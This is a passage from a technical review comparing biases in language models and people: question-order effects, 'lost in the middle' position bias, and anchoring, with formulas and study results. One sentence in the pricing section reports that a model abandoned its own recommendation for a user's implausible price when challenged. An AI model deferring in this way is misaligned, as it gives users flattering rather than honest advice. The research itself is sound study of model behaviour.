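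Other researchers doubt that quantum mathematics is needed. Moreira and Wichert obtained the same results from a classical model with the same geometry. In *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018) asked people separate questions about whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist, in both orders. The results from this and similar scenarios contradicted the quantum-like models' predictions.

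### How plain repetition satisfies the equality

Kang proves that a very simple habit also produces the equality. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let u be the chance of a yes to A when A comes first, and v the chance of a yes to B when B comes first. The two answers can differ only if the respondent does not repeat, so

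P(answers differ) = (1 − r) · [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Swapping u and v leaves this unchanged, so q is exactly 0. But the order still affects the ratings. If u and v are the poll's 50 per cent for Clinton and 68 per cent for Gore, and r is 0.4, Gore's rating when he comes second is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68, or about 61 per cent. Clinton's rating when he comes second is 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50, or about 57 per cent. Both are within a point of what Gallup found.

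Repetition alone can't explain order effects in people. It always pulls the two ratings towards each other, so it can't explain why the gap between Gingrich and Dole grew, or why both figures rose in the poll on racial hostility. It also predicts bigger order effects where the two ratings are further apart, but Kang notes that the human data show practically no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes an alternative to the quantum explanation, a class of repeat-choice models based on ordinary probability. Because such different processes lead to the same equality, satisfying it would not show that a language model judges as people do.

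### An audit of Qwen3-4B

In July 2026 Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were survey questions with the names changed (such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown for Clinton and Gore), and five were new. Kang read the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers to the first question instead of sampling replies. Kang then entered each answer into the conversation in turn, read the probabilities for the second question, and multiplied the probabilities from the two steps to get the chance of each combination of answers.

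Kang counted the equality as satisfied if q was between −0.02 and 0.02, and found that 5 pairs satisfied it and 13 violated it. These violations are weak evidence that the model differs from people, because its answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the 18 pairs, meaning that in more than half of the measurements one answer had a probability above 0.99. A respondent whose answers never vary will, in a given order, either always or never give different answers to the two questions, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1 and cannot show the small differences that make the human result interesting.

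A pass can mean little, as one of the pairs that passed shows. In one order, the model answered no to both questions practically every time. In the other, it had a 39 per cent chance of answering yes to both and a 61 per cent chance of answering no to both. Each question's rating therefore moved by 39 points, far more than in any of the Gallup polls. The pair still passed because the two answers always matched in both orders, which made q 0.

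The failures are just as hard to interpret. For 13 pairs, the model had to answer A or B, and Kang tested both ways of assigning the letters to the answers. For Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 describes neither result. In four of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the equality held.

Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey. This changed some results completely, and for one pair q went from −0.01 to −1.00, the lowest possible value. But the model's answers to seven of the eight pairs tested this way remained nearly deterministic. The technical checks all passed, so the probabilities were probably read correctly, but they did not vary enough to test the equality. Even if they had, results from a single small model would not have settled the question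 for other models.

### One respondent or a thousand

Gallup's 50 per cent for Clinton is the share of people who said yes, whereas a model's probability of 0.5 is the chance that one respondent says yes on one occasion. A population of people with firm opinions could produce 50 per cent or any other figure, even though each person would give the same answer every time. Qwen's near-certainty is therefore not evidence that it differs from a person, because nobody knows how one of Gallup's respondents would have answered if asked afresh many times.

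The same applies to the 334,800 simulated interviews, which came from 18 models. Asking one model a question 25 times measures how much its answers vary, which can't stand in for the differences between 25 people.

A tester could build an artificial population from many models, or from one model playing many characters. Kang shows that if every member satisfies the QQ equality, and the same mixture of members answers in both orders, the population satisfies it too. But a population can also satisfy the equality when none of its members do. For example, if half the members have a q of +0.3 and half have −0.3, the population's q is 0. Testers can check each artificial member separately, but they can't check each person in the Gallup poll, because each person answered in only one order. Even a perfect match between the two populations would therefore not show whether a single model responds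 to order as a single person does.

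## Do order effects in models and people have the same cause?

People recalling a word list and language models looking for a fact in a long prompt both do best with what comes at the beginning or the end, so plotting success against position gives a U-shaped curve for both. Researchers call the dip in models' performance "lost in the middle", after the title of the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues. However, psychologists' explanations for the human curve have little in common with the main explanation for models.

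### Why people remember the two ends

An early explanation attributed the two ends of the human curve to different causes. People silently repeat words while they study a list, and they repeat the first words most because there are few others to repeat at that point. In 1971 Dewey Rundus had people rehearse aloud and counted the repetitions. The first words did get the most, and people remembered them well. People also remembered the last words well despite repeating them little, supposedly because these words were still in a short-term store when recall began. Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had tested that idea in 1966 by having people count aloud for 30 seconds between the list and the recall. This eliminated the advantage of the last words but not that of the first words.

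A short-term store can't explain all recency effects, though. In 1974 Robert Bjork and William Whitten put a distracting task after every item, including the last. This should have emptied the store, yet people still remembered the last items best. In later theories, therefore, each item becomes linked to the person's mental context at the time, which drifts slowly. When recall begins, the context is most similar to what it was during the last few items, so it cues them better than it cues earlier ones.

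John Anderson asked why memory should work this way at all. His answer, known as rational analysis, is that memory fits the demands of its environment. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) summarise the evidence in *Lost in the Middle*. Things that came up recently are more likely to come up again, and human forgetting follows a curve similar to the decline over time in the chance that a topic recurs in news articles, emails and social media posts. Primacy is harder to explain this way, because someone recalling a whole list needs every word equally. But a 2021 theoretical analysis found that starting from the beginning of the list is the best strategy for recalling as many words as possible.

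Rational analysis is compatible with the other two explanations. Rehearsal and context describe how memory produces the curve, and rational analysis describes why such a memory would be useful. A model could therefore resemble people in the mechanism but not in its usefulness, or the reverse.

### Causal masking and residual connections

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted average of the vectors of several tokens. Causal masking limits this average to the token itself and the tokens before it, so that during training the model can't use the token it has to predict. A residual connection adds the token's old vector to the result, so part of the old vector survives unchanged. After the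 last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector of the final token in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt has three tokens, there are no residual connections, and attention averages evenly over every token that the mask allows. After one layer, the third token's vector contains a third of each original vector. In the second layer, it averages three vectors that are already mixtures. Token one's vector still contains only token one, token two's is half token one and half token two, and token three's is a third of each. The contributions to the final vector are therefore

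token one: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61

token two: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.28

token three: (1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.11

Early tokens gain because later tokens have already absorbed part of them, so their content reaches the end by more routes.

Now suppose that half of each vector passes straight through every layer and the other half comes from the average. In each layer, the last token keeps two thirds of its own vector, because half passes straight through and the average returns a third of the other half. After two layers its share is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. Tokens one and two contribute 0.32 and 0.24, so the middle token now contributes least. The next table extends the calculation to ten layers.

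| Layers | Share passed straight through | Token one | Token two | Token three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | none | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

When residual connections pass half of each layer's input through unchanged, the U shape disappears by the tenth layer and the first token dominates. The U shape returns when they pass 95 per cent through. Causal masking and residual connections have opposing effects, and their relative strength and the number of layers determine whether a U shape appears.

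### The general formula and its test on untrained networks

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the same calculation for any number of layers and a very long prompt. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Let H be the number of layers and α the share of each layer's result that comes from attention. Without residual connections, the density of influence at position x is

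ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

This is flat for a single layer. For two or more it rises without limit towards the start of the prompt. With residual connections it becomes

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H · δ(1−x) + Σ C(H,r) · α^r · (1−α)^(H−r) · (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!

where the sum runs from r = 1 to H, and C(H,r) is the number of ways to choose r layers out of H. Each term in the sum covers the routes that go through attention in r layers and straight through in the others. The part before the sum covers the single route that goes straight through every layer. The symbol δ stands for a spike at one point, here the last token.

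With two layers and α = 1/2, the last token gets a spike of 1/4, and the density everywhere else is 1/2 + (1/4) ln(1/x). That is 1.08 a tenth of the way into the prompt, 0.67 halfway and 0.53 at nine tenths. Influence falls along the prompt until it jumps at the last token. Human recency is much broader, covering about the last eight words in Murdock's lists. The last token of a real prompt is often a punctuation mark or formatting symbol, so a spike there would not help a model use a fact near the end.

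Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, using random weights so that training could not have shaped the result. He measured how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 tokens affected the output. The resulting curve was a lopsided U, and its rank correlation with the formula was 0.99. Switching off rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which this model uses to encode the distance between tokens, made almost no difference. Untrained versions of GPT-2, which encodes position differently, produced the same shape.

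This shows that a U can exist before training. Training then deepened the U, raising the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions from about 100 to about 1,000. It also widened the peak at the end to cover the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens. So even on Chowdhury's evidence, the broad recency effect that resembles the human one came from training.

### Three versions of the architectural account

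In an earlier theory that left out residual connections, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*) proved that the first token's share of influence approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows. The proof works even when attention is uneven, as long as every token the mask allows gets at least some minimum weight. This holds under their assumptions because the usual attention formula never gives a weight of zero. They also showed that a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens works against this effect, while adding layers strengthens it. But real models with dozens of layers don't give the first token nearly all the influence, and Wu and colleagues listed this mismatch as an open problem.

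Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put the residual connections back and measured their strength. They proved that residual connections alone do not prevent the collapse. If attention contributes the same share in every layer, however small, the first token still comes to dominate as layers are added, as it does in the ten-layer example with 50 per cent passed through. Later tokens keep some influence only if the sum of attention's shares over all layers stays below some limit. Real models have a finite number of layers, so how much influence later tokens keep depends on the actual shares.

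The researchers therefore measured the shares in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including models from the Falcon, BLOOM and Qwen families. They used these shares to predict how influence is spread over the prompt, then compared the predictions with measured influence on up to three collections of text. The predicted influence would have to move by an average of 9 per cent of the text's length to match the measured curve, compared with 62 per cent for the theory without residual connections and 60 per cent for one that passed half of each vector through. When the researchers strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the theory also predicted the direction of change in all 24 comparisons.

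The two theories with residual connections explain different things. Chowdhury objects that a theory that takes its numbers from trained models can't show that the U comes from the architecture rather than from training. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply, in effect, that Chowdhury's formula describes a steady fall and a spike rather than the broad curves found in trained models. Both points seem right. The formula explains where a bias could start, and the measured theory describes how influence travels through a finished model. As both papers acknowledge, neither theory directly explains why a model fails to find a fact in the middle, because both measure influence on the output rather than the accuracy of answers.

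### Training models on human memory tasks

Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the curve is an adaptation, which is how rational analysis explains it in people. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven words, so the end of the list mattered most.

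The models trained on free recall recalled almost everything. They showed primacy in the order of recall, tending to start with the first word and work forwards, as people often do. The models trained on running span showed recency. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together produced a U-shaped curve in free recall. Llama, trained the same way, still recalled nearly every word but started sometimes from the beginning of the list and sometimes from the end. In a similar experiment, models filled in gaps in strings of symbols. Training that combined both demands again produced a U-shaped curve, though a much shallower one in Llama.

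All of these models have causal masks and residual connections, yet the shape of the curve changed with the training task. This is the strongest evidence against treating the U as a fixed consequence of the architecture. It agrees with small experiments in which Wu and colleagues trained networks to find the label of an item among eight. The networks showed a U only when the right answer was usually at either end in the training data. Those with a positional encoding could also learn to favour the middle if the training data did. However, these networks were shallow, and Chowdhury's formula predicts a much deeper valley in networks with many layers.

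The demands of the task explain recency better than primacy, since free recall gives the model no reason to prefer early words. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads the words one at a time and carries a summary forward, showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer that reads the list without a causal mask and so can look in both directions, did about equally well at all positions and was about equally likely to start recalling from any of them. This suggests that primacy comes from processing a list in order. Causal masking is only one way to get primacy, because a recurrent network doesn't need a mask. The study compared just these two networks, which differ in many other ways, so it can't identify the exact cause.

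In many trained transformers, some parts of the attention mechanism give most of their weight to the first token, even when it means little. This is called an attention sink. Salvatore and colleagues disabled attention in the layers where the sink was strongest. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first word, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer showed a U-shaped recall curve. Performance on running span did not change significantly. So the two ends of the curve seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, as Glanzer and Cunitz found in people. But disabling attention in a whole layer removes more than the sink. The researchers partly addressed this by disrupting attention to other positions, which harmed recall only near those positions.

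### Where the accounts agree

The architectural and adaptive accounts are compatible if the architecture provides a starting point that training then changes. Salvatore and colleagues attribute primacy to the task and the architecture together. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) describes a similar division in a mathematical theory, in which training determines which positions gain or lose influence and residual connections are a separate source of recency.

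Researchers still dispute how strongly the starting point constrains a trained model. Chowdhury argues that training has trouble filling the valley because tokens in the middle receive a weak learning signal, for the same reason that they have little influence. In a run of 100 training steps, the valley became deeper relative to the end of the prompt, but the run was very short and used ordinary text, which may not reward the model much for using the middle. A better test would train a deep network on a task in which the answer is usually in the middle and measure how far the valley fills.

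The closest human counterpart to causal masking is rehearsal. People have more chances to repeat an early word than a later one, just as a transformer has more routes for passing on an early token. But rehearsal takes time and effort, and people stop when they are distracted, whereas the mask applies to every prompt in the same way. Residual connections have even less in common with a short-term store that empties within half a minute. The two curves therefore probably arise from different mechanisms, and the better case for a common cause is that both memories adapted to similar demands.

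Wu and colleagues suggest a more direct connection. People pay most attention to the beginning and end of what they hear or read, so writers may put important information there. A model trained on such text would then learn to give more weight to those positions. Human memory would be part of the cause of the model's bias, even though the model doesn't remember as people do. Wu and colleagues leave this as an open question because nobody knows where important information tends to appear in natural text.

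### Why influence does not decide preference

None of these theories was built to explain which of two options a model judge prefers, and they predict it poorly. Suppose a judge always preferred the text with more influence on its output, and influence followed a U, highest at the start and end of the prompt. Given an article and two summaries, the judge should prefer the summary farther from the article, which is the second if the article comes before them and the first if it comes after. But the judges that Zarei and colleagues tested mostly favoured the summary next to the article.

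The common architecture also can't explain why models differ. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20b both have causal masks and residual connections, yet one favoured the last score on a rubric and the other the first. They differ in details such as the number of layers, and under the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues, each model can have its own curve. But those details stay the same when the prompt changes, and DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from favouring the first summary to favouring the second when the article's position in the prompt changed.

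The strength of the bias also depends on the criterion and the language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of twelve judges in several languages, found that they picked whichever response came first in both orders in 15 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2 per cent. On a scale where zero means no bias, their bias towards the first response was 0.20 for relevance but only 0.06 for how natural the text sounded. It was 0.20 or 0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and between 0.07 and 0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Quality gaps between the responses may explain part of this variation. A fixed curve of influence can't explain it alone, because the curve would be the same for every criterion and language.

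Greater influence also does not imply preference. Influence measures how much the output would change, in either direction, if a token changed. Suppose a judge gives the first text a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4. Two equally good texts, each worth +1, then score 0.6 and 0.4, so the first wins, but two equally bad texts, each worth −1, score −0.6 and −0.4, so the second wins. The order term b in the formula for paired comparisons favours the same slot whether the texts are good or bad. Testers could distinguish unequal weighting from a fixed preference for one slot by running the swap test separately on pairs of strong texts and pairs of weak ones.

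Extra influence from words in certain positions could more easily explain order effects within a single text. In the adjective experiment, models that scored one candidate at a time tended to give the higher score when the good qualities came last, as they would if they gave more weight to recent words. That weighting would not explain why GPT-4o preferred the opposite order when it saw both candidates together.

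In people, too, the memory curve doesn't explain every order effect. Voters can see all the names on a ballot at once, so they don't have to remember any. Krosnick and Alwin explained the advantage of early options in written lists by satisficing, which means settling for the first option that seems good enough. A model judge that answers with a single token can't do this in the same way, because it has processed every option before it answers. A judge that writes out its reasoning first might dwell on the first option, but that would need to be tested separately.

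Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. When judges assessed one criterion at a time, wrote an analysis first and could answer "equal", they disagreed with themselves most about how informative the summaries were, in a median of 42.7 per cent of pairs, and least about fluency, in 4.0 per cent. Comparing information is harder because the judge has to work out which important facts each summary kept. The judges often called the summaries equally fluent in both orders. Such a fallback could explain when order matters, in models and perhaps in voters who know little about the candidates, but not which position will benefit.

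## Do irrelevant numbers anchor models as they anchor people?

An irrelevant number can sway a judgement, an effect called anchoring. It is one of the best-replicated effects in the psychology of judgement, and researchers have often found it in language models. However, many of their tests used numbers that a sensible reader could have taken as hints. The results are more mixed when the prompt makes clear that the number is random.

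### The wheel and the dice

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each subject said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

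Psychologists often express such results as an anchoring index, which is the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found a similar effect in German legal professionals. The lawyers read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice loaded to total 3 or 9. They said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. The sentences averaged 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, an anchoring index of 0.42. Expertise and experience did not reduce the effect.

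Anchoring has replicated well, but mostly with numbers that carry some information. In 2014 researchers in the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found large effects on all four. Their anchors were true statements, such as "San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York". *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect stays large after correction for publication bias. If two groups' estimates are normally distributed and their averages differ by that much, a random member of the higher group gives the larger estimate about 72 per cent of the time.

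The same meta-analysis found smaller effects, or none, for random numbers, for numbers on a different dimension from the answer, and for numbers that people saw without having to compare them with anything. The wheel and dice experiments gave striking results, but they used random numbers, for which the wider evidence of anchoring is weaker.

### Why would a random number matter?

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. This is clearest when people supply the anchor themselves. For example, many Americans who are asked when George Washington became president start from 1776 and count forward. When an experimenter supplies the anchor, the theory implies that people adjust in one direction, away from it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence of such one-way adjustment.

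Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that the comparison question makes people test whether the anchor could be the right answer. They look for facts that fit it, and those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. A lawyer who considers a nine-month sentence thinks of what makes the crime serious. In another experiment in the dice paper, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high anchor. The theory also explains why a number that people merely see has little effect. But the theory suggests that anchoring should activate examples associated with the anchor's value, and a 2021 study by Štěpán Bahník found that it did not.

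In 2018 Falk Lieder and colleagues argued that stopping early can be a rational use of limited effort. In their model, the mind starts at the anchor and makes a series of small corrections, each of which takes time and removes part of the remaining error. Suppose an estimate starts 40 points from where unlimited thought would take it, each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance, and a step justifies its effort only if it removes at least three points of error. The first step removes ten points. After five steps the distance is 9.5 points and another step would remove only 2.4, so the person should stop. If accuracy mattered twice as much, the threshold would fall to 1.5 points, and the person should take seven steps and stop 5.3 points away. Incentives should therefore reduce anchoring without removing it. The theory explains why people stop early better than it explains why they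 start from a number they know to be random.

### When moving towards the number is right

A number from a knowledgeable source ought to move an estimate. Suppose a person's own guesses are typically off by an amount s, and the source's numbers by an amount h. If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives the source's number a weight of

w = s² / (s² + h²)

When both are typically off by 20 points, w is 0.5. People who followed this rule perfectly would show an anchoring index of 0.5, slightly higher than that of the subjects in the wheel experiment. If the number is random, it is unrelated to the answer and the right weight is zero. The index alone can't distinguish bias from reasonable use of a relevant number, so a test needs a number that the model should ignore. Thorstad defends anchoring in code generation by arguing that the contents of a prompt are usually relevant.

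The most direct test is to present the same number once as random and once as informative. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) did this with 50 factual questions. Each anchor was the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. Jhang attributed it to an unrelated random-number generator in one version of the prompt and to a "reliable reference source" in the other. Jhang computed the index on logarithms so that it measures ratios.

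With the random numbers, the small open model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's answers differed by a factor of about 2.15, so they changed almost in proportion to the anchor. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, which means that its answers differed by about 3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from autumn 2026, also had a small index, and Jhang found no statistically reliable effect of random numbers on either it or gpt-oss-120b. This is evidence that some recent models discount a number that they have been told is random, though the test may have missed a small effect.

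### Models that know the answer, or the experiment

GPT-6.1 Sol was hardly moved by the random numbers either, but this is little evidence that it resists anchoring. In a trial run, it and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew the answers to so many of the questions that Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for both models. People who know that Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members have no need to estimate its share, and would say 28 per cent whatever number the wheel showed.

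Famous experiments are also difficult to use as tests because textbooks and web pages describe their results. A model trained on those pages might answer 25 after seeing the number 10 and 45 after seeing 65 because the pages report that people do. It might also recognise the experiment and avoid the bias. Memory of the experiment can therefore make a model look either more human or less biased than it is.

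Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking new questions. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used the African question only to check that the method worked and left it out of the totals. The other questions asked about groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries, with anchor pairs ranging from 10 and 65 to 35 and 90. Each prompt stated where a roulette wheel had landed and asked for a comparison with that number. These questions still closely resemble the original, so a model could recognise the pattern even if it had never seen the exact wording.

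Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, had the model DeepSeek-R1 write new questions. People then checked them and kept those whose answers common models did not know. The resulting set, SynAnchors, has 100 questions. But Jhang took most of his questions from this set, and some of the newest models knew too many of the answers. A question that is obscure for one generation of models may be easy for the next, and once the questions are online, later models may train on them.

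### Slot machines and fjords

SynAnchors tests two kinds of anchoring. In 60 questions, the model first makes a comparison, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gives its own number. The other 40 mention an unrelated number, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114", before asking for something like the weight of a pelican. The researchers asked the models each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the answers after high and low anchors differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, since people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. For questions with unrelated numbers, they required a significant shift and an average relative change above 20 per cent. The table gives the percentage of questions that met these criteria for five of the eleven models.

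| Model | After a comparison | After an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 33.3 | 5.0 |

Across both kinds of question, the share ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-235B to about 61 per cent for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. All of these models are now old. In the larger ones, unrelated numbers had much less effect than numbers in a comparison, as in people.

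The slot-machine figures probably overstate the effect, because the relative change includes random variation. Suppose a model estimates a pelican's weight as 8 kg or 12 kg, at random and equally often, whatever the prompt contains. The average relative change between random pairs of its answers is about 21 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. The significance test should exclude most such cases, but with a hundred pairs even a slight shift can be significant, and the measure does not include the shift's direction. A noisy model could therefore count as anchored even if its answers shifted slightly away from the number. This matters most for the smallest models, whose answers are likely to vary most.

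Valencia-Clavijo avoided sampling noise by reading probabilities directly from six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The program computed each model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100%, first after the low anchor and then after the high one. Averaging the answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected answer for each anchor, which can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely answer. Most shifts went towards the anchor, though their size varied greatly between models.

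Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They took 100 questions from a database of human anchoring studies and offered nine possible answers to each, including both anchors. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that contained a number. The control replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length, so the two prompts differed only in whether they contained a number. They averaged the results over 20 orders of the options, which keeps position bias out of the result.

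All four models tested moved towards the number on average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shifted most, by 14 per cent of the range of answers towards low anchors and 20 per cent towards high ones. On a question whose answers ranged from 15 to 49 days, a 20 per cent shift would be about seven days. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved by only 6 per cent towards low anchors and 2 per cent towards high ones. Since the slot machine's number was also one of the options, part of the effect may come from a tendency to pick an answer that already appears in the prompt. Such copying would shift the expected value just as a changed estimate would.

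### Prices, offers and earlier scores

Numbers in real prompts are seldom random, and a number that carries some information can still have too much influence. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told model agents acting as sellers to use anchoring in price negotiations, and found that it influenced the buyers much as it influences people. But a buyer can learn something about the seller from an opening offer, so responding to it isn't necessarily a mistake.

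Pricing tests gave very different results for different models. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the anchoring index was 13 per cent for GPT-4o and 6 per cent for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor. The timing of a suggestion can matter more than the number. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that when a user suggested a price and then asked "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the user's, even when it was implausible. ChatGPT changed its advice more cautiously. Deferring to a user who seems to disagree is a different problem from anchoring, but both can produce the same reply.

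Earlier scores can also affect model judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges gave lower scores when told about a previous evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores changed most, by 0.7 points on average. The prompt describing the previous evaluation generally lowered scores more than one that only presented the task as a revision, but it added other details along with the number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the number's effect. A previous score is also evidence about quality, but its influence is a problem when an organisation counts the second judge as an independent check on the first.

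Models that read images are affected too. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), a number added to the input accounted for between 18 and 77 per cent of the variance in six such models' scores. The effect depended on the wording, and with one wording Qwen3-VL-4B copied an anchor of 8. The number had less effect when the prompt presented it as other people's opinion, although it is most informative in that version.

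### Does thinking longer help?

If anchoring comes from stopping too soon, models that reason at length before answering should show less of it. Huang and colleagues found the lowest rates of anchoring in their two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. But these were also much larger than most of the other models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning lowered the rates.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning models with closely related non-reasoning models, and in two cases compared the same model with reasoning on and off. The seven models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The tests came from Malberg and colleagues' collection and used a version of their control-and-treatment score. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring clearly shifted answers in the same direction as in people, and it did so in all seven models. The average anchoring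 score of 0.163 corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 options on an eleven-option scale.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect. Kraishan counted the reasoning tokens each model used, because the limit set by the user did not reliably predict that number. Claude Haiku 4.5 used between 0 and about 600 on average, GPT-5.1 never used more than about 120, and DeepSeek-R1 did not keep to the limit. Most of the models were therefore tested over only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. The study also used only five anchoring questions, all of the same type as the one about allocating more than 74 per cent. If a model treats such a number as a hint, further reasoning provides no grounds for discarding it. Longer reasoning might still help when the number is plainly random, but Kraishan did not test that.

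Even a clear null result in models would not refute Lieder's theory about people. The theory assumes that each step of thought corrects part of the error left by the anchor, but a model may use its tokens for something else or to justify the anchored answer.

### Where the number acts inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using activation patching. They disrupted the part of the prompt that held the anchor, restored the model's original internal state at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the original answer came back. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in layers before the middle of the network. The researchers concluded that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it works more through early associations between words than through later processing.

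That conclusion may apply only to Llama. Owusu and colleagues traced which connections between a model's components carry the effect. These were mostly in the earlier layers in the Llama models, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues could not have seen this difference because they examined a single model on ten questions.

To check that they had found the right connections, Owusu and colleagues used the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its score for the anchor. Call this gap m. They kept a small set of connections as they were in the prompt without a number and replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt. The share of the effect that the set accounts for is then

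f = (m with the set kept − m anchored) / (m without a number − m anchored)

If m falls from 5 to 1 when the number is added, and keeping the set brings it back to 4.6, then f is 0.9. In the base version of Qwen, 5 per cent of the connections gave an f of 0.92 for low anchors. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. A set found in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen gave an f of only 0.29 in the base version. Further training therefore changes which connections matter most, and a repair made inside a model may stop working after the model is trained again.

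### How close is the parallel?

Irrelevant numbers usually shift models' and people's estimates in the same direction, and they tend to have more influence on both after an explicit comparison. The size of the effect varies widely among models, from near-copying of the number in Qwen3-8B to almost no effect in gpt-oss-120b. It is hard to say whether individual people differ as much. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that existing measures can't reliably show who is more easily anchored. The human figures are group averages, so a single model may fall well above or below them and still be similar to some people in the group.

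Anchors seem to affect both people and models more when they are uncertain. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman found in 1995 that anchors had more effect on questions that people answered with less confidence. Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman reported a related result for models in a separate 2026 paper. Confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This is probably the closest similarity between people and models, but one would expect it of almost any system that combines a number it is given with information it already holds. When probability is spread over many answers, a small shift can change which answer is most likely.

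Warnings do little to reduce anchoring in people or models. In 1996 Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that people had difficulty avoiding anchoring even when told about it. Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint removed the effect in GPT models of the time. Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models, and the following percentages of questions were still anchored.

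| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Request to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
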